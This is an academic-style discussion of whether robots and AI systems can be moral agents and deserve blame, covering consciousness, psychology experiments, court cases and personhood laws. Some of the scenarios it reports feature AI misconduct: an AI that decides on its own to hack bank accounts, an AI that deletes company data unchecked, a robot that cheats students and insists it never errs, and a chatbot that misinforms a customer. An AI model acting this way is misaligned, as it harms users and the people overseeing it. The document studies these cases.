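Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, holds that there is sometimes a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker, even granting for the sake of argument that the machine is equally competent, morally and otherwise. Semler thus rejects a view called Indifference, on which there is never such a reason and a robot that was a genuine moral agent could take over any decision that a human moral agent makes.

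The thesis contrasts two cases. In one, Mel's car has broken down, and a mechanic has to decide whether to move her up the queue because her cat is ill at home. Mel deserves a fair hearing from somebody who can weigh her claim against the other customers' claims, and a machine without feelings could give her that. In the other, a military commander has to decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on a mission that might kill her. Semler thinks it matters in this case whether the commander can feel anything.

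Semler traces the difference to two asymmetries. Human moral agents have feelings, while artificial ones, by assumption, have at most the cognitive and behavioural side of emotions. Human moral agents are also moral patients, whereas Semler assumes that a being without consciousness can't be wronged. A robot could therefore violate a person's privacy but couldn't have its own violated. These asymmetries rule out some relationships with artificial agents. If Bert only pretends to love Ernie, Ernie doesn't have the relationship he thinks he has, however well Bert pretends. People who use the companion chatbot Replika may love it sincerely, and may be better off for it, but Semler compares their attachment to a fan's one-sided relationship with a celebrity.

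The asymmetries also affect who should sit in judgment. An artificial juror would be immune to irrelevant sympathy, which sounds like an advantage. But jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers, and part of what gives them authority is that they might one day stand in the dock themselves. A machine that can't suffer a punishment is never in that position. (A jury as a whole isn't conscious either, but each of its members is.)

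Doctors are an intermediate case. Semler sees little reason to prefer a human doctor to an equally good artificial one for a single screening. Over years of treatment, though, a patient may want a doctor who feels how serious things are, even if the medical advice would be the same. The robot nurse's tasks differ in a similar way. Deciding which of two patients gets the last available physiotherapy appointment resembles the mechanic's decision. Sitting with a man the night before a dangerous operation is different, at least if he wants company from someone who can worry about him.

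Semler infers that if nothing can wrong an artificial moral agent, people may punish it in whatever way works best, including in advance or for things it didn't do. This is hard to combine with treating the robot as fully responsible. Among people, the main difference between blame and conditioning is that the innocent have grounds for complaint. If the robot would have no grounds to complain about being punished for an overdose that another robot gave, then "punishment" here means something like adjustment and doesn't depend on desert. A follower of Semler could still claim that the robot acts for moral reasons and should answer for what it does, but would have to give up either the claim that it *deserves* blame or the assumption that it can't be wronged.

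Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that on Rawls's account, a being is a person if it has a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and that neither requires feelings. They think a machine with both would have claims of its own even if it couldn't suffer, though those claims would differ a good deal from ours. On their view, punishing it for something it hadn't done could be unjust even if it felt no pain.

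### When nobody knows

Most of these arguments are about machines that lack consciousness, but hospital staff have to decide what to do about the overdose even though nobody can tell them whether the robot feels anything. Torrance (2014) describes a realist view on which that question has a correct answer, though it may be impossible, even in principle, to give it with assurance.

Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a machine is sentient and sees no more evidence of feeling in present algorithms than in rocks. The staff can follow that rule, but it doesn't show that the robot feels nothing, and Véliz allows that caution may be appropriate if machines become much more like us. Madva's argument against blaming zombies also depends on being certain that they are zombies. Madva expects that if we met beings that behaved just like people, we would sooner doubt the scientist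 who called them zombies than withhold our resentment or sympathy. A robot trained on human writing is a harder case, because it may have learned only to sound hurt or sorry.

Several practical conclusions hold whichever way the facts turn out. The sister can ask the robot why it skipped the check, test its answer against its other choices, and take it off the ward if it doesn't improve. Véliz might call this debugging and Semler might call it holding an agent answerable, but they would recommend much the same steps. The people who built, bought and supervised the robot also keep their share of the responsibility. Véliz fears that calling machines moral agents will let these people escape blame. That is a reasonable prediction of how companies will behave, but the robot's makers wouldn't be innocent just because the robot was also at fault.

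Behdadi and Munthe proposed redirecting the debate towards normative questions of this kind. Véliz finds it unsatisfying to stop asking whether machines are truly moral agents, because if they aren't, somebody else has to take responsibility. In the overdose case, though, the hospital can hold the manufacturer and the managers responsible for their part without settling whether the robot is a moral agent.

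Other conclusions do depend on whether the robot is conscious. Making it suffer for the overdose is possible only if it can feel, and even then it might be cruel, because being able to suffer doesn't show that it could have done better. Only someone confident that the robot both feels and deserves to suffer would have a reason to try, and nobody can justify that confidence now. Semler's permission to punish a machine for things it hasn't done no longer applies either, because it relied on *knowing* that the machine couldn't be wronged. There is a stronger case for repairing the robot and restricting what it does, because these measures prevent further overdoses whether or not it is conscious. If it might be conscious, though, there is some reason to choose the gentler of two equally effective repairs.

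The patient who spent the night under observation may also want an apology. The robot can truthfully tell him that it gave the wrong dose, should have checked the chart, and now checks it every time. It shouldn't tell him that it feels terrible, because he couldn't confirm this from its words or from anything the hospital knows about it.

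## How people and courts assign blame when a machine does harm

The patient who got the morphine overdose may well be angry with the robot nurse, whatever philosophers conclude about it. Psychologists usually study such reactions by asking people to judge a machine in a short story, but in one early study a robot cheated participants in person.

### The robot that withheld twenty dollars

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Robovie chatted with each student and then judged a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for finding seven items within two minutes. The hunt was easy enough for everybody to win, but Robovie always announced that the student had found only five (Ackerman, *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*). If a student protested,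 it replied that it never made mistakes like that. Some students accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students held Robovie accountable to some degree, though less than they would a person and more than they would a vending machine. Half thought it was conscious, and about 30 per cent thought it had emotions. If all 40 answered both questions, about 26 held it accountable and about 12 thought it had emotions, so at least 14 held it accountable without thinking it had emotions.

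These students were wrong about the robot, because people were secretly controlling it the whole time. Under Sullins's first test, it was a telerobot and its operators were to blame. According to Time, Robovie told the students that it was responsible for the decision. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists this part of the session under "Claiming Responsibility; Asserting Authority". Some students may simply have believed this claim, which somebody else had written for the robot.

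### A man and a machine in the same dilemma

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked 316 people online about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. A repairman or a repair robot could divert it onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner instead. People expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, although they generally thought he was allowed to divert it.

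Sympathy may explain the difference, since almost anyone can imagine being unable to bring themselves to kill a man. Chen and Xie's *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026) concludes from this line of research that empathy softens people's blame of humans but not of robots. If that is right, people who think an agent has feelings may blame it less, because the feelings give it an excuse. Ruijten, Frank and colleagues (2021) found something similar with a robot that admitted its wrongdoing. In their online studies, people's willingness to punish the robot had more to do with its apparent lack of emotion than with its apparent agency. In the laboratory, though, people did not want to blame or punish the robot.

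Chen and Xie presented the mine train case to 1,002 Americans in August 2025. This time, 71.1 per cent thought it permissible for the man to divert the train, and the same percentage thought it permissible for the robot. When the description added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the figure for the robot fell to 61.8 per cent, although people could have worked that out for themselves, since every repair robot has programmers. Chen and Xie asked whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should be done, but not who was to blame.

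Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, asked people about a missile strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. In this scenario, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgments about an AI, compared with 51 per cent for an autonomous drone. Those who did judge the machines blamed them in a different pattern from a human pilot, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision, and less readily saw machines that way. A human nurse who says "the doctor told me to" may therefore get more understanding than a robot that says the same thing.

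Sullins's argument relates most closely to what people think goes on inside the machine. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer 2021) compared a human, a corporation and a robot run by an AI, each of which knowingly risked serious harm. The 513 participants blamed all three to a broadly similar extent and ascribed similar knowledge and desires to them. When people could say that the robot only "knew" about the risk, in scare quotes, they were generally unwilling to do so. This counts against Mallory's make-believe account as a description of how people talk about such robots, though not as an account of what is true of the robots. Oddly, people blamed the robot less when harm resulted than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense a danger of excusing the humans responsible.

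### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, report five studies of an AI system that is involved in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI and its human user separately, from 0 to 100. In some versions the user ordered the hack. In others the user only asked for money and the AI decided to get it by hacking, or the AI chose both the goal and the method. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that a human did the hacking after a request from the AI. The average ratings for blame were:

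| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

An AI that decided to hack got less blame than a human who made the same decision. The AI's blame fell by more than 25 points when a human had ordered the hack, compared with only about 7 points for a human acting on the AI's order. People seem to assume that a human can refuse. Whether the AI had also chosen its own goal made almost no difference, which suggests that people care much more about whether a machine chose the harmful act than about how independent it was otherwise.

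Participants also rated how far each party could have foreseen the outcome. They rated the AI's foresight at 52 when it followed an order and 69 when it chose to hack, although it did the same thing to the same accounts. Foresight ratings rose along with blame, but it isn't clear which caused the other, because people who had already decided to blame the AI may have credited it with more foresight to justify doing so.

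In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had decided to hack, this description lowered the average blame for the human user from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing different and participants could have given everyone 100. Adding a careless developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found a more even trade-off, in which blaming either the human or the machine reduced blame for the other. In their studies, blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on whether the violator was human.

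### Whether blame follows belief or feeling

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tried to separate the two by describing the same character, Alice, in five ways. She was either a human or one of four machines, which differed in whether they could plan and act (agency) and whether they could feel (experience). After exclusions, 625 people in Britain rated how harmful, intentional and wrong Alice's actions were in nine stories, such as one in which she gives women lower pay rises. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the equation

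W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI,

where W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention, the last two measured from 0 to 1. (They also used a version that adjusts for differences between participants.) The B's show how much weight people gave to each factor. For humans they were 0.204, 0.372 and 0.226, and for the machines together 0.334, 0.216 and 0.158. Suppose an act does the greatest possible harm. Going from no intention to full intention then raises its wrongness by 0.372 + 0.226 = 0.598 if a human did it, but by only 0.216 + 0.158 = 0.374 if a machine did. People paid more attention to a machine's results and less to what it meant to do.

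People judged the machine more as they judged the human when its description gave it more agency, but not when it gave it more experience. This is the most direct evidence that people can apply much the same standards to a machine without thinking that it feels. However, the study concerns judgments of wrongness, which is easier to ascribe than blame. Its definition of "agency" also includes memory, self-restraint and telling right from wrong, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ascribing beliefs.

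Results from mock jurors are less clear. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in cases where generative AI had done harm. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One participant gave it 65 per cent because it had deleted a company's data without checking first. The fault people gave the AI was barely related to how much agency or experience they saw in AI (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero). But the questions about agency and experience concerned the systems participants used in daily life, so someone could think that the chatbot on their phone plans nothing and still believe that the program in the case decided to delete the data.

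A survey seems to point the other way. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues questioned 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Strong majorities of both groups agreed that AI systems with subjective experience should be held accountable for what they do. But the question covered only systems that respondents were confident had subjective experience, so it doesn't show what they would say about a robot that felt nothing.

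The evidence fits ascribed planning and foresight better than ascribed feeling. None of these experiments varied whether the machine believed it had a duty, which should matter most if Sullins is right. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, asking whether each human or company in a case had an obligation to prevent the harm and was able to. Among those who had caused harm unintentionally, a party with more of these two features received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of comparisons, compared with about 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. If people judged robots the same way, a duty would increase a robot's share of the blame, but nobody in this study answered those questions about the AI.

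### Why a habit of blaming doesn't justify the blame

Experiments like these show whom people blame, but not whether the blame is deserved. In Robovie's case, it clearly wasn't. Similarly, until 1846 English law could require the forfeiture of a cart or an animal that had killed someone, but people today don't take this as evidence that a cart can deserve blame.

Small changes in wording also affect judgments of the same machine. Mentioning programmers lowered approval of the mine robot's act, and splitting the AI into two components lowered blame for its user. According to *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, removing words for mental states from the stories and clarifying the question about responsibility together reversed a pattern in people's answers, so that they ascribed more intention and praise for good consequences than for bad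 ones, to humans and robots alike. When participants read that a robot "knew" about a danger and then agree that it knew, they may only be accepting what they read.

People who blame a robot in a survey may not mean it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) lists ten attitudes that someone might express by calling a chatbot conscious. Some people believe it, while others are giving the answer they think a survey expects, showing loyalty to a group, or imagining something for fun. The same could be true of someone who moves a slider to 70 to blame a robot, and that person would not necessarily treat the robot as blameworthy when deciding whom to sue.

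Including robots in the social practice of blame isn't enough to make them responsible, as a defender of ascription could argue it is, because practices can be mistaken by their own standards. People stop blaming a nurse when they learn that somebody pushed her hand, and many of the students would presumably have stopped blaming Robovie when they learned about the operators. The experiments can still help predict what juries will do and where the law may need to guard against it.

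### What courts ask about a mind

Legal liability often depends on the defendant's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many American states, distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. None of these definitions refers to what it was like to be the defendant. Courts regularly find that companies knew things, without supposing that a company feels anything. (Feelings do matter elsewhere in law, where a victim's pain can increase damages and a defendant's fear can support some defences.) A court could therefore, in principle, ask what a robot knew without settling whether it was conscious. So far, courts have focused instead on the people and companies behind the machine.

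*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) began when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told Moffatt to apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline didn't give the reduction after a trip, and it refused a refund. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

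Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The claim required showing that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The chatbot's beliefs, if it had any, were irrelevant. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't establish that chatbots can't be agents in any sense. Even if the chatbot had been as capable as a human clerk, the airline would normally have been liable for it, as employers are for their staff.

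In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), by contrast, the Singapore Court of Appeal did have to find somebody's knowledge. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by computer program. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside market prices. B2C2's program fell back on a price that its programmer had set for times when data was missing, and sold ether at about 10 bitcoin each. The going rate was about 0.04, so the buyers paid roughly

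10 / 0.04 = 250

times too much. The buyers were customers whose positions Quoine's own software was closing automatically. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. Under Singapore's common law, this defence required the other side to have actually known about the mistake, but no human at B2C2 had been watching when the program made the trades. The majority instead considered what the programmer had known between writing the program and the trades. The defence failed because he hadn't set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would pay it. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

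The majority's approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as B2C2's did, but it works less well for a robot nurse built on a language model. Suppose this robot had read that the doctor had cut the morphine dose and then gave the old dose anyway. No programmer knew anything about that patient, so a court would find no relevant knowledge in the programmer's mind, even though the correct dose was in the robot's records and affected what it told the sister. The court could count the robot's information as the hospital's, as it might with an employee's, or it could follow Mance and ask what a reasonable person would have realised. Counting the robot's information as the hospital's would come close to ascribing a belief to the robot, but it would require no finding about experience, and the hospital would still pay.

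### Laws about personhood and autonomy

Some state legislatures have tried to settle the status of AI in advance. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws that exclude AI from legal personhood, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or managing companies, and make people answer for the harm the systems cause. A Missouri bill from the same year is titled the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act.

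A law can't change whether a machine is sentient, but a legislature can decide who may own property or be sued without settling that question. Ships and companies have had legal standing without feeling anything, and a state could deny personhood to a machine that did feel. Sullins similarly argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. Laws that deny robots personhood therefore don't contradict him, but they do prevent a court from acting on his conclusion by making the robot a defendant.

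California took a narrower approach with Assembly Bill 316, which has been in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can no longer defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves open whether a machine can be autonomous, and it doesn't make anybody automatically liable. A hospital could still argue that its robot didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. Foreseeability will probably be the hardest of these to judge, because arguing that a company couldn't have predicted what its machine did is close to arguing that the machine acted autonomously.

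Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between developers and deployers, according to how much each contributed, in discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems influenced. They also report that the European Union will hold producers strictly liable for AI products released from 9 December 2026, so victims won't have to prove negligence.

American law could instead treat the machine like an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and because the total of 64 per cent exceeded the state's 60 per cent threshold, the employer could be required to pay the victim's whole award. If a court treated the robot nurse this way, jurors could openly assign part of the fault to the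 robot, and the hospital would pay the robot's share.

### Responsibility gaps and scapegoats

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody may deserve the blame for what a learning machine does. We hold the maker or operator of an ordinary machine responsible because they can control and predict it, but nobody may have enough control over a machine that changes its own rules through experience. Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for a choice they didn't make and couldn't predict, and that the weapon itself can't be responsible because nobody could punish it. He concluded that it is wrong to use such weapons.

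Sullins's argument appears to fill the gap, since a robot that believes it has a duty could bear some of the responsibility, but Deborah Johnson and Joanna Bryson think this is the wrong remedy. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Johnson argued that computers have no intentions of their own and act only as parts of a system that includes the people who design and use them. She worried that calling computers moral agents would hide those people's role. Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people could use robots with legal personhood to shield themselves from liability. A company could assign its risks to a robot with no money, and a victim who sued the robot and won would get nothing.

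The mock jurors' answers show how victims could lose out even without such a scheme. After the jurors had divided the fault, Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one juror first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The second time, that juror assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000, even though the juror had learned nothing new about what the victim did.

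In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors who could no longer blame it gave some of its share to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this shift happened because removing the AI enlarges everyone else's share if the proportions stay the same. But in 26 of the 95 judgments where the comparison was possible, the victim or the user got more than the old proportions would have given them. Some jurors may just have changed their minds on rereading the case. The study couldn't test for this because it had no comparison group that could blame the AI both times. Still, people who blame a machine evidently don't always transfer that blame to its owner when they have to choose a human or a company.

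Carro and Lagnado's participants also gave the developer a large causal role, even when they thought that the AI had played a leading part. So people don't see a responsibility gap just because a machine acted autonomously. Matthias, however, was asking whether blaming a human would be fair. It can be, even if no one controlled the particular act. The hospital couldn't have predicted that the robot would skip its check that evening, but it could decide whether to let a machine that behaves unpredictably handle morphine, and how closely to supervise it. If it took that risk carelessly, it is to blame for doing so. If it tested the robot well and watched it closely, there may be no human who deserves blame for the harm. The hospital or an insurer should still pay in that case, but that doesn't make the robot guilty.

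### Guide dogs and guard dogs

Sullins argues for sharing responsibility by comparing robots with dogs. On the usual model, a person who uses a tool to harm someone else gets the blame. Sullins thinks this is too simple even for dogs, which can be counted as a technology thousands of years old because people have bred and trained them for their own purposes. People praise a good guide dog as well as its trainer, and Sullins gives two reasons to praise the dog: it performs a valuable function well and, more controversially, it has wants and some autonomy. A hammer also performs its function well, so only the second reason could make the dog something like a moral agent.

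Sullins compares robots that can make some moral decisions but fall short of full agency to guard dogs. If a guard dog bites a postman, most of the blame belongs to whoever decided to keep it and put it there. Sullins says the same about robots in police work and warfare, where he considers the decision to own and operate them the most important moral question. His view is less radical than his title suggests, and it answers much of Johnson's worry, because the dog's contribution can help explain the bite without reducing what the owner has to pay.

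Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, accepts that dogs can share responsibility but denies that robots can, because a trainer works with a nature the dog already has, while people make all of a robot's nature. Balogh argues that even a robot that learns does so in a way its designers chose. Balogh answers the objection that evolution designed the dog by saying that there is no evidence of intention behind evolution, whereas engineers intend what they build.

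This makes responsibility depend on origins, as Hakli and Mäkelä's argument did, and it faces similar exceptions. Breeders have shaped some dogs very deliberately, and training often leads language models to do things their developers neither intended nor foresaw. The comparison with dogs is also weak because Sullins thinks dogs are probably conscious. Someone who praises a guide dog may be responding to its apparent affection for its owner, and may not want to praise a robot that guides just as well. The guard dog is a safer comparison because the reason for blaming its owner doesn't depend on what the dog feels.

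Malle and Scheutz point out that blame can regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot can take the blame into account when it next makes a choice. Dogs learn from being scolded, as people do. But if a hospital robot forgets every complaint at midnight, a patient achieves nothing by scolding it, and the hospital would do better to send the complaint to the engineers.

### Blaming too soon and recognising too late

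Sullins warns that people shouldn't use lesser machines as if they were full moral agents, but should grant a machine that status as soon as it deserves it. If people treat the robot nurse as an agent when it isn't one, the hospital may escape blame and the patient may be left angry at a machine that owes him nothing. If it is an agent and people refuse to treat it as one, they may ignore its account of the overdose or blame a ward sister for the robot's choice. They may also wrong the robot, if Sullins is right that it would have rights.

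Let *p* be the probability that the robot is a real agent, *F* the cost of treating it as one if it isn't, and *R* the cost of refusing if it is. Treating it as an agent is then the better bet if

p × R > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + R).

If blaming a mere machine is four times as bad as refusing to treat an agent as one, we should treat a robot as an agent only if the probability that it is one is above 4/5. For most present machines, that threshold would be a good reason to refuse.

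These harms depend partly on the law. The main danger of treating a machine as an agent too soon is that its makers and owners might escape responsibility. Rules like California's make that harder. If they reduced *F* to a quarter of *R*, the threshold would fall from 4/5 to 1/5. People who want to recognise artificial agents therefore have a reason to support strict liability for the companies that make and use these machines, since it would make premature recognition much less harmful.

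The threshold also depends on how the robot is to be treated. Asking it why it gave the wrong dose does little harm even if it is a mere machine, so a small probability of agency is enough to justify asking. Letting it carry blame in place of its manufacturer could leave the patient without compensation, so that should require near certainty. Peters describes an attitude that suits the less risky measures, which is to *accept* a claim as a working assumption for practical reasons without believing it. Hospital staff could accept that the robot is answerable, question it on that basis, and still honestly tell a court that they don't know whether it is a moral agent.

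Refusing to recognise a real agent could be a hard mistake to correct later, even if it seems harmless while such machines are rare or nonexistent. Companies would have built their business on owning these machines, and in states such as Idaho and Utah, a court convinced that a robot was an agent could not recognise it as a legal person until the legislature acted.
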